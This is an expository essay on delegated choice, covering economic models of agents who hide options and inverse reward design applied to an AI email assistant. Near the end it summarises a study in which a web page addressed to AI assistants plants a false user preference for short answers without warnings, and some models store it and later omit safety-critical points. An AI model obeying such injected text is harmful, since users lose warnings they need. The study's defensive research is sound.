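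The argument still works if the state is unsure about the harm, provided that harm and control costs are unrelated. A benevolent dictator who could see the firm's costs but was as unsure about the harm as the state would minimise the cost of control plus the expected harm. A firm that pays a tax equal to the expected harm minimises the same sum, so the state does as well as the dictator would. By the same reasoning, a user who isn't sure how much she will like each email could state the value she expects it to have.

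Kaplow and Shavell add that a state limited to one tax rate can still learn from the response. In the example above, a planner who names a price of 7 and receives 5 units can infer that θ is 2 and name a price of 6 next time. If she orders 3 units, she gets 3 in either case and learns nothing from the amount. Weitzman had pointed out that a planner who orders a fixed amount can learn from the producer's costs instead, if she can monitor them accurately. But Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that a producer that expects the planner to adjust the price may change its output to influence her.

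A single price is sometimes nearly as good as the full schedule. With quadratic functions like those in the example, the best price falls short of the schedule by an average of

σ²B″² / (2C″²(C″ − B″)).

This equals 1 for the original benefit function and 1/3 for the flatter one, and it shrinks to zero as benefits approach a straight line. Kaplow (2010) makes a similar point about greenhouse gases in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*. A few years' emissions barely change the total in the atmosphere, so the harm from an extra ton stays about the same and a constant tax is almost right over that period, though it could be badly wrong over decades.

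#### Objections to schedules

Weitzman considered richer messages but left them out. He thought it clearly infeasible to send the producer instructions for every possible state of costs and benefits, because they would be expensive to draw up, hard to understand and soon out of date. Much of this objection doesn't apply to a benefit schedule, which doesn't mention the producer's costs. Weitzman conceded that there was "no legitimate justification" for ignoring a schedule of expected benefits. He restricted himself to prices and orders because they are simple and familiar, and he assumed that anything more complicated would cost too much to use. Kaplow replies that people already cope with income taxes whose rates rise with income, often by looking up what they owe in a table.

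A rough schedule can capture much of the gain. Suppose the planner offers 8 for each of the first three units and 6 for each further unit. The producer makes 4 units if θ is 2 and 2 units if θ is 6, so this two-part price does as well as the full schedule in both cases. If θ were unexpectedly 1, the two-part price would give the planner 20, compared with 18 from a price of 7 and 20.25 from the full schedule. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that the best combination of instruments must do at least as well as a pure price or a pure quantity, since each is a special case of a combination. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues (2020), in *Quantities with Prices*, likewise find that a supply of pollution permits that responds to their price is more efficient than a fixed cap or a fixed tax when costs are uncertain. An email user might similarly ask for humour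 up to a joke or two and for professionalism after that.

Schedules are harder to use when several firms pollute the same air. The harm from one firm's emissions depends on what the others emit, so no firm can know its exact tax when it decides how much to pollute. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to estimate the tax after a few rounds, but they admit this is partly an informal judgment. They also leave out administrative costs and politics. The problem of several firms doesn't arise for one user with one assistant.

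A more serious difficulty for the user is that she cares about many qualities of an email, while the planner's schedule is a curve for a single quantity. Ten qualities with ten levels each would give ten billion combinations, so in practice she needs a formula, such as humour multiplied by professionalism, which will leave some qualities out. Shavell, in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, raises a similar objection to taxes, which can seldom reflect every variable that significantly affects the expected harm. A formula does cover emails the user has never thought of, such as the mock invoice. But if it scores only humour and professionalism, the assistant may choose that email even though the recipient is likely to mistake it for a real bill.

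## Permitted lists, and agents that hide options

A user who wants to rule out mock invoices can give the assistant a permitted set, a list of the emails it may choose from. In the model of delegated search, this means stating one value for every email on the list and a far lower value for everything else. Since the listed emails all have the same stated value, the assistant returns the one with the smallest penalty.

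That works badly in the four-email example. Emails that the user with a humour weight of 0.79 likes more have larger penalties, so the assistant always returns the listed email she likes least.

If she lists all four, she gets the professional email, worth 0.613. If she lists only the funny one, she gets 0.790 whether or not the assistant can write the others. Listing only her favourite, the witty one, risks getting no email, so she should do that only if she is at least 78% sure the assistant can write it. In either case she leaves out the professional email, although she would rather have it than nothing.

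### Forbidding projects she would like

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) study a principal who delegates the choice of a project to an agent with different preferences. She can check the characteristics of the project he chooses, but she doesn't know which other projects were available to him.

The original motivation was merger control. Suppose a firm could propose a merger that adds 10 to its profits and costs consumers 2, or one that adds 4 to its profits and gives consumers 6. A regulator who cares about the sum of profits and consumer gains would approve either, so the firm proposes the first, and the total gain is 8. If she blocks every merger that harms consumers, the firm has to propose the second, and the total gain is 10. But if the first merger was the only one possible, blocking it loses a gain of 8.

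The working-paper version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), sets out the general model. Each project gives the agent a payoff a and the principal a payoff v. The principal may also care about the agent's payoff, but the example below leaves that out. The agent has a random number of projects, and each project's payoffs are drawn independently from a distribution the principal knows. She can't pay him to choose well. Before he sees his projects, she commits to a permitted set, and he then picks his favourite project from it.

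Her best permitted set is a minimum standard that depends on how much the agent likes the project. She permits a project if

v ≥ r(a).

If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, r(a) is above zero for every project he values at all, so she forbids some projects that would benefit her.

To see why, suppose she starts by permitting every project with a positive v and then raises the bar slightly. She loses only projects that were worth almost nothing to her. In return, an agent whose favourite was one of those projects may have to choose another, which on average will be worth clearly more to her than nothing. This gain is larger for projects the agent likes a lot, because those are the ones the agent is most likely to choose over something better for her, so the bar rises with a.

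In one of their examples, a is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and v anything from −1 to 1. The number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so finding one project says nothing about how many others there are. The best bar is then

r(a) = μa / (4 + μa).

If the agent has four projects on average, the principal permits a project worth 0.5 to him only if it is worth at least 0.33 to her, and one worth 1 to him only if it is worth at least 0.5 to her. She turns down a project worth 0.4 to her and 1 to him because she expects to get 0.5 from whatever he would choose instead. If he has ten projects on average, the minimum for a project worth 1 to him rises to 0.71.

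The rule works only if the principal can commit to it. An agent who reports that he has nothing on the list may well have another project that she would now be glad to accept, and if he expects her to give in, the list no longer restrains him. Armstrong and Vickers also find that when the agent has to work to find projects, the principal may have to permit more of them, including some that harm her, because otherwise he would put less effort into searching.

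### What a simple bar guarantees

The best bar in this example is a curve, and finding it requires detailed knowledge of both parties' payoffs. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study a much simpler rule. Their agent draws a known number of options independently from a distribution and proposes one. The principal accepts it if its value to her is above a single bar, θ, whatever it is worth to him. They compare her average payoff with what she would get if she saw all his options and chose for herself.

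With the right bar, she gets at least half as much, however different his preferences are from hers. Her payoffs can't be negative in this model, and the bar that works is the median of the best option's value, so that the best option clears it half of the time. Leaving ties aside, the proof is short:

1. Half of the time, at least one option clears the bar. The agent then proposes one that does, so she gets at least θ. This contributes θ/2 to her average.
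2. Take any single option. At least half of the time, none of the others clears the bar, so if this one does, he has to propose it. She therefore collects at least half of the amount by which each option can be expected to exceed θ.
3. The best option is never worth more than θ plus the sum of all these excesses. She gets at least half of that total on average, and so at least half of the best option's average value.

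No bar can guarantee the principal more than half of what she would get by choosing for herself. Suppose a safe option worth 1 to her is always available, an excellent one worth 10 is available only 10% of the time, and the agent always prefers the safe one. If she permits both, the agent proposes the safe one and she gets 1. If she permits only the excellent one, she gets 10 a tenth of the time, or 1 on average. If she chose for herself, she would average 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. As the excellent option becomes rarer and proportionally more valuable, the share she gets by delegating falls towards a half.

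The guarantee rises to about 63% if the agent's payoffs are unrelated to hers. If she can also see what the proposal is worth to him, it approaches 74.5% as the number of options grows.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also cover a case closer to a user with a prior over X. Both parties know every option, what it would be worth, and the probability p that it is feasible. Only the agent can check whether an option is feasible, at a cost of c. The principal should then apply her bar to an option's value minus c/p, the average amount spent to find a feasible option of that kind. She again gets at least half of what she could achieve by searching herself, after deducting search costs. If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

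The guarantee is only a half because it has to hold for every distribution. The table uses Armstrong and Vickers's example again, with four projects on average. Neither paper gives these figures, but they follow from the example's distributions.

| Rule | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|
| She sees every project and chooses | 0.57 |
| The rising bar, r(a) | 0.50 |
| The best single bar, about 0.35 | 0.49 |
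| She permits every project worth more than 0 to her | 0.43 |
| A single bar at the median, about 0.65 | 0.41 |

The best single bar does almost as well as the rising one, so here she gains little from knowing how much the agent likes each project. The median bar gets her 73% of the ideal, well above the guarantee, but she would have done better to permit every good project, because the median bar protects her against the worst distributions and is too strict for this one.

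### Choosing without a prior

The principal needs a prior to set any of these bars. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, consider a principal without one, such as a university overseeing appointments in departments whose job markets have little in common. Like the email user without a reliable prior, she minimizes her largest possible regret, which is her loss compared with getting her favourite available project.

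Their solution uses random approval, which Armstrong and Vickers had shown can beat any fixed list. In Armstrong and Vickers's example, the agent has two projects. Each is equally likely to be good, worth 1 to her and 0.5 to him, or poor, worth 0.1 to her and 0.9 to him. If she permits both kinds, he proposes a poor one whenever he can, and she gets 0.325 on average. If she bans poor projects, she gets 0.75. If she approves poor projects half of the time, an agent with a good project still proposes it, because 0.5 is more than half of 0.9. An agent with two poor projects now gets one approved half of the time, which raises her average to 0.7625.

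When the agent can propose only one project, Guo and Shmaya's best rule has two tiers. The principal always approves a project that is worth enough to her. She approves any other project with a probability that falls as the agent's own payoff from it rises. An agent who has a top-tier project proposes one, and an agent who has none proposes the project that gives the principal the highest expected payoff. Guo and Shmaya suggest that this may explain why American firms demand returns well above the cost of capital before they approve an investment.

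She does better if he can propose several projects. Suppose he has one worth 10 to him and 4 to her, and another worth 4 to him and 9 to her. If her rule approves his favourite half of the time when he proposes it alone, he can get an average of 5 that way, so he won't mention the other project unless he still gets 5. She can give him that by choosing his favourite with probability 1/6 and hers with probability 5/6. Her average is then about 8.2, compared with 2 when he proposes only his favourite, because she can choose the other project instead of rejecting everything. Guo and Shmaya prove that allowing more than two proposals doesn't reduce her largest regret any further.

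A principal without a prior can also rely on competition between agents. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023), by Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, the principal collects proposals from several agents and accepts the one she likes best. If the agents know one another's options, the one who has her favourite must propose something at least as good for her as the best that any rival could offer, or he may lose. This protects her only if the agents are similar, because a much stronger agent can win with a proposal much worse for her than his best. If the agents don't know one another's options, then in some cases with dissimilar agents, or with payoffs that are related to hers, there is an equilibrium in which every agent proposes the option that is worst for her among those he has.

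### An agent who chooses what to reveal

Each of these principals can describe every project she might want to permit, even if she doesn't know which ones exist. The principal in Auster and Pavoni can permit only options that she can name, and she is unaware of some that the agent could take. He decides whether to tell her about them. The two of them proceed as follows:

1. The agent shows her as many of the missing options as he likes.
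2. She chooses a permitted set from all the options that she now knows.
3. He learns the circumstances and picks an option from that set.

The options lie along a scale, like the specification of a machine that a procurement manager has been asked to buy. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents the circumstances. The agent always wants a higher option than the principal does. In the main example, the agent's ideal option is θ and the principal's is θ − β, where β is the agent's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen option and their ideal.

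If she knew every option, she would let him choose freely up to a cap. Below the cap, she benefits from his knowledge of θ but accepts his bias. If every θ is equally likely and the bias is 0.1, the best cap is 0.8. The cap matters only when θ is between 0.8 and 1. θ averages 0.9 in that range, so the option she wants averages 0.8.

Auster and Pavoni's first three propositions describe what he reveals:

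- **Proposition 1.** If she is unaware of the cap she would set with full knowledge, he does better by hiding some options than by revealing them all. This requires that her best permitted set under full knowledge is unique and includes options right up to the cap, and that the cap meets a strict version of the usual condition for a maximum.
- **Proposition 2.** Suppose also that she never loses by filling a gap in a permitted set. Then he reveals everything if and only if she already knows of the cap. If she doesn't, and her payoff has a single peak as the cap rises, he hides one band of options around it. She then permits everything he would use below the band, and the single option at its upper edge.
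- **Proposition 3.** With squared losses, a constant bias and a mild condition on the distribution of θ, the band extends equally far on either side of the cap. That distance is the one that suits him best, unless she already knows of an option closer to the cap, in which case the band stops there.

He gains because she has to settle for the options nearest to her preferred cap. With a bias of 0.1, he does best by hiding every option within 2(√2 − 1) × 0.1, or about 0.083, of her preferred cap of 0.8, which means everything between 0.717 and 0.883. Both edges are equally far from 0.8, so she is indifferent between stopping at 0.717 and also permitting 0.883. By assumption, she breaks the tie in his favour and permits 0.883. If he had hidden slightly more above the cap than below it, she would have refused the higher option.

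Hiding the band also takes away options he would have used. But when θ is just below 0.8, he misses his ideal only slightly, and small misses matter little when losses are squared. When θ is above 0.8, his ideal was already out of reach, and the higher option usually brings him closer to it.

The table compares their average losses. The agent's column and the row for the known option at 0.85 aren't in the paper, but they follow from the model's assumptions.

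| Situation | Permitted set | Principal's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows every option | 0 to 0.8 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| He hides his preferred band | 0 to 0.717, and 0.883 | 0.0095 | 0.0009 |
| He hides options, but she already knows of 0.85 | 0 to 0.75, and 0.85 | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |
| She sets no limit | 0 to 1 | 0.0100 | 0 |

Hiding the band raises her loss by only about a tenth and cuts his by two-thirds. But the cap saved her just 0.0013, and hiding the band removes about two-thirds of that saving. Her protection depends on which options she knows about, not how many. She could know of every option below 0.7 and above 0.9 and still bear the full extra loss. If she knew only of 0.8, he would show her all the others.

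The band also widens as the bias grows. A more biased agent faces a lower cap, so raising the highest permitted option helps him in more circumstances.

A principal may leave a gap in a permitted set even when no one has hidden an option. In *Delegation without Priors*, the principal knows every option but has no prior over θ. Her random rule always permits one low default, always forbids a band just above it, and sometimes permits a range of higher options whose ends vary. With a bias of 0.5, the default is about 0.41 and the band runs to at least 0.59. When θ is 0, the agent wants 0.5, and no option above the band is closer to 0.5 than the default is, so he chooses the default. Her largest expected loss is about 0.17, compared with 0.25 under the best fixed list.

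### Doubting an option and never having thought of it

Auster and Pavoni contrast their principal with one who can describe every option but doubts whether some are available. If filling gaps never hurts her, the doubtful principal permits the whole range up to a cap, whatever the agent reveals. Each option she adds either fills a gap or turns out not to exist, which does her no harm. The agent may still push the cap up by leaving her in doubt about the options near it, depending on what she infers from his silence. But he can't get her to leave out the options between 0.717 and 0.8, because she can list them without his help.

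When a principal doesn't know every option, it matters whether she lists what the agent may do or what he may not do. If she knew every option, "choose anything up to 0.8" and "choose nothing above 0.8" would have the same effect. But if she can name only the options she knows, a list of forbidden options leaves the agent free to choose anything she has never heard of, so he has no reason to tell her about it. In the example, a principal who knew of hardly any options could forbid hardly any, and her loss would be close to 0.01, as if she had set no limit.

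She might try to describe options she can't name, for instance by permitting "anything similar to these". Auster and Pavoni point out that whether this helps or harms her depends on details she is unaware of. They suggest instead adding a contract clause that lets the agent propose new options once he knows θ, and lets her accept or refuse them.

Suppose the bias is again 0.1 and the known option nearest to 0.8 is 0.9. Without the clause, the agent hides the same band as before, but with it he can safely hide everything between 0.7 and 0.9 at the start, which is more, because he can bring up any of those options when he needs it. She first permits 0.9 and everything up to 0.7. Both end up better off, as her loss falls from 0.0095 to 0.0093 and his from 0.0009 to 0.0003.

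The clause works because she draws only a rough conclusion from each proposal. If θ is 0.78, he proposes 0.78. She is unaware of the other hidden options, so she concludes only that he prefers 0.78 to both 0.7 and 0.9, which is true for any θ between 0.74 and 0.84. On average over that range, she does better by accepting 0.78 than by letting him choose from the original list.

A principal who understood the agent's strategy would know that θ was exactly 0.78 and would refuse. He would then fall back on 0.7, which is very close to her ideal of 0.68. So she accepts some proposals she should refuse. But when θ is 0.82, accepting stops him from taking 0.9, which is much too high for her, and her gains in such cases outweigh her losses from accepting the wrong proposals.

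Renegotiation can still leave her worse off, because it encourages him to hide more options at the start. In this example, she gains only if she knows of an option within about 0.12 of the cap (1.21 times the bias). If the nearest one she knew of were 0.95, he could eventually use any option up to 0.95, and her loss would be 0.0098, compared with 0.0095 without renegotiation.

### Evidence from investors

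In a companion paper from 2022, Auster and Pavoni apply the theory to financial advice. The agent is an adviser, and the principal is an investor who doesn't know all the available products. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 customers in the Italian retail investment sector and used background questions to build an index of each investor's knowledge. They tested whether the index was related to how many products the investor had been offered and how extreme those products seemed.

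Less knowledgeable investors reported shorter menus and more extreme products. The theory predicts this pattern, since an agent facing a less aware principal leaves out more moderate options.

However, the survey can't show that advisers hid anything, because it records only what investors said they were offered, not what advisers held back or why. An adviser might keep the menu short to avoid confusing a beginner. Beginners may forget some of the products they saw, or find ordinary ones extreme. Investors who know more may also differ in wealth or choice of bank, which could affect what they are offered. A stronger test would compare each menu with the adviser's full range, or randomly vary how knowledgeable the customer appears to be.

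### An assistant with no stake in the outcome

Like these agents, the email assistant has its own ranking, but it doesn't try to influence the user's instructions through what it tells her.

The reasons for forbidding acceptable options depend only on the ranking. The user left the professional email off her list because the assistant would otherwise have chosen it, whether or not the assistant gained from that choice. If the assistant had no penalties and she could state her true preferences, she would have no reason to use a list.

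Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee also holds, because their proof doesn't depend on the agent's motives. It requires only that the options be independent and that the agent return an option above the bar whenever it has one. An assistant that picked at random among the emails that cleared the bar would meet the second condition, but one that sometimes overlooked a good email would not.

Random rejection works only on an agent who changes his proposal because he fears a refusal. If an assistant would write the same draft anyway, the user loses the rejected drafts and gains nothing. She also doesn't have to promise the assistant anything for a second proposal, so she can ask for two drafts and keep the better one.

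She still can't name options she is unaware of. If she happens to be unaware of the options between 0.717 and 0.883, she will write the same permitted set, and an assistant with the same bias will leave her with the same loss of 0.0095. But an accidental gap could be anywhere, whereas a biased agent puts the gap where it helps him most. A gap of the same width well below the cap would raise her loss only from 0.0087 to 0.0090.

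An assistant with no stake in a choice may still serve someone who has one. Auster and Pavoni note that their model also describes an agent who decides which options to make available, rather than which ones to mention. The operator of a shopping assistant does this when it chooses which sellers the assistant can search. If the operator earns more when customers buy expensive products, it has a reason to leave out the moderately priced ones, even if the assistant follows the customer's instructions faithfully.

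## What the assistant can infer from preferences stated with the wrong options in mind

So far, the assistant has taken every statement at face value. It could do better if it knew, or could guess, which options the user had in mind. She chose her words to get a good result from those options, so the assistant can infer what she wants and then look for that among the options it can produce.

### Working backwards from an email request

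Suppose the assistant can write all four emails and the user states a humour weight of 0.9, but the assistant knows she was thinking only of the funny email and the professional one. It can't conclude much from the exact figure. If those were the only two options, any stated weight above 0.8 would get the funny email, so everyone who prefers that email has a reason to state one. Her true weight could be anything from about 0.707 to 1.

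*Generative AI as Economic Agents* doesn't take this step, and the calculations below are not in the paper, but they use its four emails. The user's two weights mark a point on a quarter circle, and the angle of that point gives her balance between humour and professionalism. Suppose that every angle that fits her request is equally likely. Her humour weight is then about 0.900 on average and her professionalism weight about 0.373, which gives the emails these average values:

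- Funny: 0.900
- Middling: 0.849
- Witty: 0.823
- Professional: 0.373

The funny email is the best guess, but there is a 41% chance that she would like the witty one better. If the assistant first asks which of the two she prefers, she gets her favourite either way, and the average value rises to 0.973. The question is therefore worth about 0.073 to her, minus the effort of answering.

Asking her to choose between the funny email and the professional one would reveal nothing, because her request already shows which of the two she prefers. Asking about the funny email and the middling one would reveal exactly as much as asking about the funny one and the witty one. In both cases, she prefers the other email to the funny one whenever her professionalism weight is more than half her humour weight.

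The best guess also depends heavily on the prior. If the assistant treats every humour weight from 0.707 to 1 as equally likely, instead of every angle, the witty email has the highest average value, at 0.914, and the funny one falls to 0.854. Her request gives no reason to prefer either prior. But if the assistant asks first, the average is 0.976 with equally likely weights and 0.973 with equally likely angles, so asking also reduces the harm from a poor choice of prior.

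Sometimes a stated preference suggests that the user had other options in mind. Nobody who knew all four emails and their penalties would have reason to claim 0.81, because that claim gets the middling email, which is nobody's unique favourite. A user who claims 0.81 is probably either telling the truth or exaggerating with a shorter list in mind. If she is telling the truth, the witty email is worth 0.181 more to her than the funny one. If she is exaggerating with two emails in mind, and every angle is equally likely, the funny email is worth 0.077 more on average. The assistant should write the witty email if it thinks the chance that she is telling the truth is above about 30%.

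These calculations assume that the assistant serves the user and ignores the designer's penalties. If it still subtracted them, understanding the user better wouldn't remove their effect on its choice. It could ask her which email she prefers, learn that it's the witty one, and still send the middling one because its penalty is smaller.

### Stated objectives as evidence

The general version of this idea comes from robotics. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) consider an engineer who writes a robot's reward function, the numerical objective it maximises, with a particular environment in mind and checks that the robot behaves well there. They argue that when the robot later meets something new, it should treat the reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it.

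They assume that she is more likely to choose a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. In the terms of the email model, write x₀ for the option that her statement u′ would have got her from the set she had in mind. The probability that her true preferences are u is then proportional to

P(u) × exp(β × u(x₀)) / Z(u).

- P(u) is how likely those preferences were before she said anything.
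- β measures how good she is at choosing statements. If it is zero, her statement carries no information.
- Z(u) adds up exp(β × the true value of the result) over every statement she could have made. It corrects for preferences under which every statement would have led to a good result, since such preferences don't explain why she chose this one.

(The robot in the original paper doesn't always take the best route, so the paper uses the average true value of its routes in place of u(x₀).)

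Suppose, for simplicity, that the email user can only ask for the funny email or the professional one, and that β is 10. A user with a humour weight of 0.79 asks for the funny email 85% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.6 does so 12% of the time. A request for the funny email therefore multiplies the odds of the first weight over the second by about seven. As β grows, the probability that the second user makes that request approaches zero, and the assistant can infer from the request that the humour weight is between 0.707 and 1.

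The formula doesn't include the witty email because the user didn't have it in mind. The assistant can infer from her request what she would think of that email only because it shares qualities, humour and professionalism, with emails she did have in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The designer wrote a reward function for a map of dirt and grass, which told the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The test maps were also 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took the reward function literally often had no reason to go around the lava. A robot using the method drew a sample of reward functions that would have worked equally well on the original map. Some penalised lava and some didn't, so it planned each step as if the one that scored that step lowest were true.

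The second robot entered lava less often, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numerical readings. All the methods did much worse when the robot first had to sort every square into one of the three kinds of terrain the designer had thought of, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. An email assistant with the same rule would always write the funny email because, given the request, that email is worth at least 0.707 to the user, while the witty one could be worth as little as 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that doing better would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

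Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, worked out which questions to ask the user. In their example, Alice adjusts her shopping assistant's objective until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She would pay $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight), but she doesn't tell the assistant because it hasn't picked one yet. The next time, it buys her a red-eye. Inverse reward design wouldn't have prevented this, since the assistant could infer from her objective only that the nonstop flight was the best of the first set of flights.

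The assistant can fix this by asking Alice about flights that weren't the best. When it asks her to choose between an objective that would pick a $6 red-eye and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight, she chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she dislikes red-eyes. The question about the middling email works the same way. In tests with simulated users, as few as five small questions of this kind led to better choices in new situations than the original method did. Mindermann and colleagues didn't test the method on real people, who might find such questions hard to answer.

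### When the assistant is wrong about what the user considered

These inferences require the assistant to know which options the user had in mind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the assistant is wrong about those options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

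The email assistant makes the same mistake if it assumes the user knew about all four emails. It then interprets a stated weight of 0.9 as a decision to reject the witty email, and concludes that her true humour weight is above 0.894. It therefore doesn't ask her anything, and a user whose true weight is 0.79 loses 0.218.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as an incomplete record of what she intends, partly because it leaves out the alternatives she rejected. The prompt also leaves out alternatives that never occurred to her, so the assistant often can't tell from it whether she rejected a missing option or never thought of it.

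Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by whether the robot assumed too many options or too few, and by whether the person had considered the best option. They simulated 24 cases of each kind, in which a robot learned from a person's choice of route across a grid. Regret here is the reward the robot would have earned with the right assumption minus the reward it earned.

| Options the robot assumed the person had | Had she considered the best option? | Average regret |
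|---|---|---|
| Fewer than she really had | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than she really had | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some extra and some missing | Yes | −0.001 |
| More than she really had | No | 0.228 |
| Some extra and some missing | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because a wrong assumption often didn't change the robot's behaviour. The average in the last row was large because of a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

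An assistant can learn the opposite of the truth about a person's preferences if she picks the better of two bad options and the assistant believes she turned down only better ones. Suppose an email user thinks the assistant can write only a dull email or a nearly blank one, and she picks the dull one. If the assistant believes she was choosing between dull, middling and witty emails, it may conclude that she dislikes both humour and professionalism.

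Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the true set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret. If both arrangements are also equally likely, the average regret is zero. The email user doesn't meet the first condition, because she says one thing with two emails in mind and another with four.

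Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should, if in doubt, assume that the person had many options. That reduces the risk of the disastrous errors in the last row. But the peanut shopper and the email user belong in the fourth row, where the robot goes wrong by assuming too many options. Freedman and colleagues based their advice on simulations that mostly drew the sets of options at random, whereas real people tend to overlook particular kinds of option. They also suggest asking the person which options she considered, which works in either case.

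### What later research adds

Inverse reward design (2017) and the study of mistaken choice sets (2020) both relied on small simulated worlds. Researchers have since studied what people believed when they gave feedback, and have tested targeted questions on real people.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well. A system that accounted for this mistaken belief could have learned from the ratings that the viewers liked grasping rather than hovering.

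In their theory, a person's values are a weighted sum of features, and her feedback reflects the features she believes are present. They prove that the system can recover her values for every outcome if her beliefs about the cases she rated cover all the combinations of features that can occur. If the email user rates the funny email at 0.79 and the professional one at 0.613, the assistant can work out that the witty email is worth 0.79/2 + 0.613 ≈ 1.008 to her, although she has never thought of it. But it can't infer from those ratings how much she would mind if her colleague mistook a mock invoice for a real bill, because neither email carries that risk. The system must also know what she believes. Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to approximate this, but they haven't tested it.

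Watching a user over time doesn't necessarily fill such gaps. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that a person is learning to make good choices. In general, the observer can learn which action the person prefers in each situation but not how she ranks the others. So an assistant could watch a user settle on asking for the funny email and never learn how she would rank the other emails.

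Asking the person is more direct. The method in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps every set of weights consistent with what the person has said and uses preference questions to narrow the range. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot first work out what the person's teaching left unclear. For example, someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may carefully avoid her laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what her demonstration seemed to show about people, and asks her to choose between two movements that differ in how close they come to a person. It also tells her what it is unsure about.

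In simulations, discarding the unreliable evidence improved results by 13% on average after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept it. In a study with 12 participants, both discarding this evidence and giving explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and participants found questions with explanations easier to answer. However, Merker and colleagues told the robot which feature was unclear, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself. In the simulations, the robot sometimes discarded good evidence and needed several questions to recover.

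The explanations also had a drawback. Some participants felt constrained when the robot asked them to focus on one feature, and one said she liked balancing the features herself. In simulations with one unclear feature, the results improved at first and then declined, because answers about that feature alone didn't show how to weigh it against the others. The question about the funny and witty emails avoids this problem because the user has to weigh humour against professionalism to answer it.

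### Preferences stored for later

Many assistants now save notes about their users and apply them to later requests. An assistant can then apply a preference that suited the options at the time to a different set. If the assistant saved the email user's claim of 0.9 when it could write only two emails, and an update later added the other two, she would lose 0.218 on every email without having said anything new.

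Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested a common stored preference, "Prefers short, simple answers", on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. In each, the assistant's memory held a few facts about the user, who asked a question that didn't mention the main risk. For example, a user with a portable generator and an attached garage asked where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer had to include two or three critical points, such as the danger of carbon monoxide. Cahyono compared each model's answers with and without the stored preference, and counted a point as missing only if two other language models both judged it absent.

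| Model | Answers missing a critical point, no stored preference | The same, with the stored preference | Choices made for the user, with the stored preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

The last column shows how often the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 20 decisions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. Without the stored preference, the models did this at most 3% of the time.

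In 78% to 96% of cases where an answer left out a critical point, nothing in the answer indicated the omission. Short answers could include these points. For example, with the preference stored, Gemini's 23-word answer to the generator question included the advice to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

A user who asks for short answers is probably thinking of earlier replies that rambled, and shortening those might have removed nothing she needed. So the assistant can't tell from her request whether she would still want short answers if they left out warnings. The reward function in the grid world was ambiguous about lava for the same reason.

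To avoid the literal reading, Cahyono had the assistant first list what the user must know, without looking at the notes about her preferences, and then write a short answer that included those points. He tested this in a harder condition, in which the notes also described her as anxious and she asked for a simple answer. The share of answers missing a critical point fell from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. It also fell for the other three models, but no model's share fell as low as it was without the stored preference.

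The assistant may also store a preference that the user never stated. Cahyono had the models summarise a web page containing the claim, addressed to AI assistants, that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as her preference every time, and 93% of Gemini's later answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical point. Claude never saved it. An assistant can't infer anything about a user from someone else's words, so it needs to record where each preference came from.

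The study doesn't show that these omissions harm people. When another language model played the user and made a plan from each answer, the share of harmful or uninformed plans barely changed, perhaps because that model already had information about the risks. Language models also wrote and checked the scenarios, and no subject expert reviewed them.

### Does reinterpretation override the user?

An assistant that doesn't take a user's stated preferences literally may give her something she didn't ask for when she meant exactly what she said. Suppose a user whose true humour weight is 0.95 states it honestly. An assistant that assumes she was thinking of two emails, and that considers all humour weights above 0.707 equally likely, will write the witty email. That email is worth 0.787 to her and the funny one is worth 0.950, so she loses 0.163 because the assistant wrongly assumed she had made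 a mistake. For a user with a weight of 0.79, the same policy raises the value of the email from 0.790 to 1.008.

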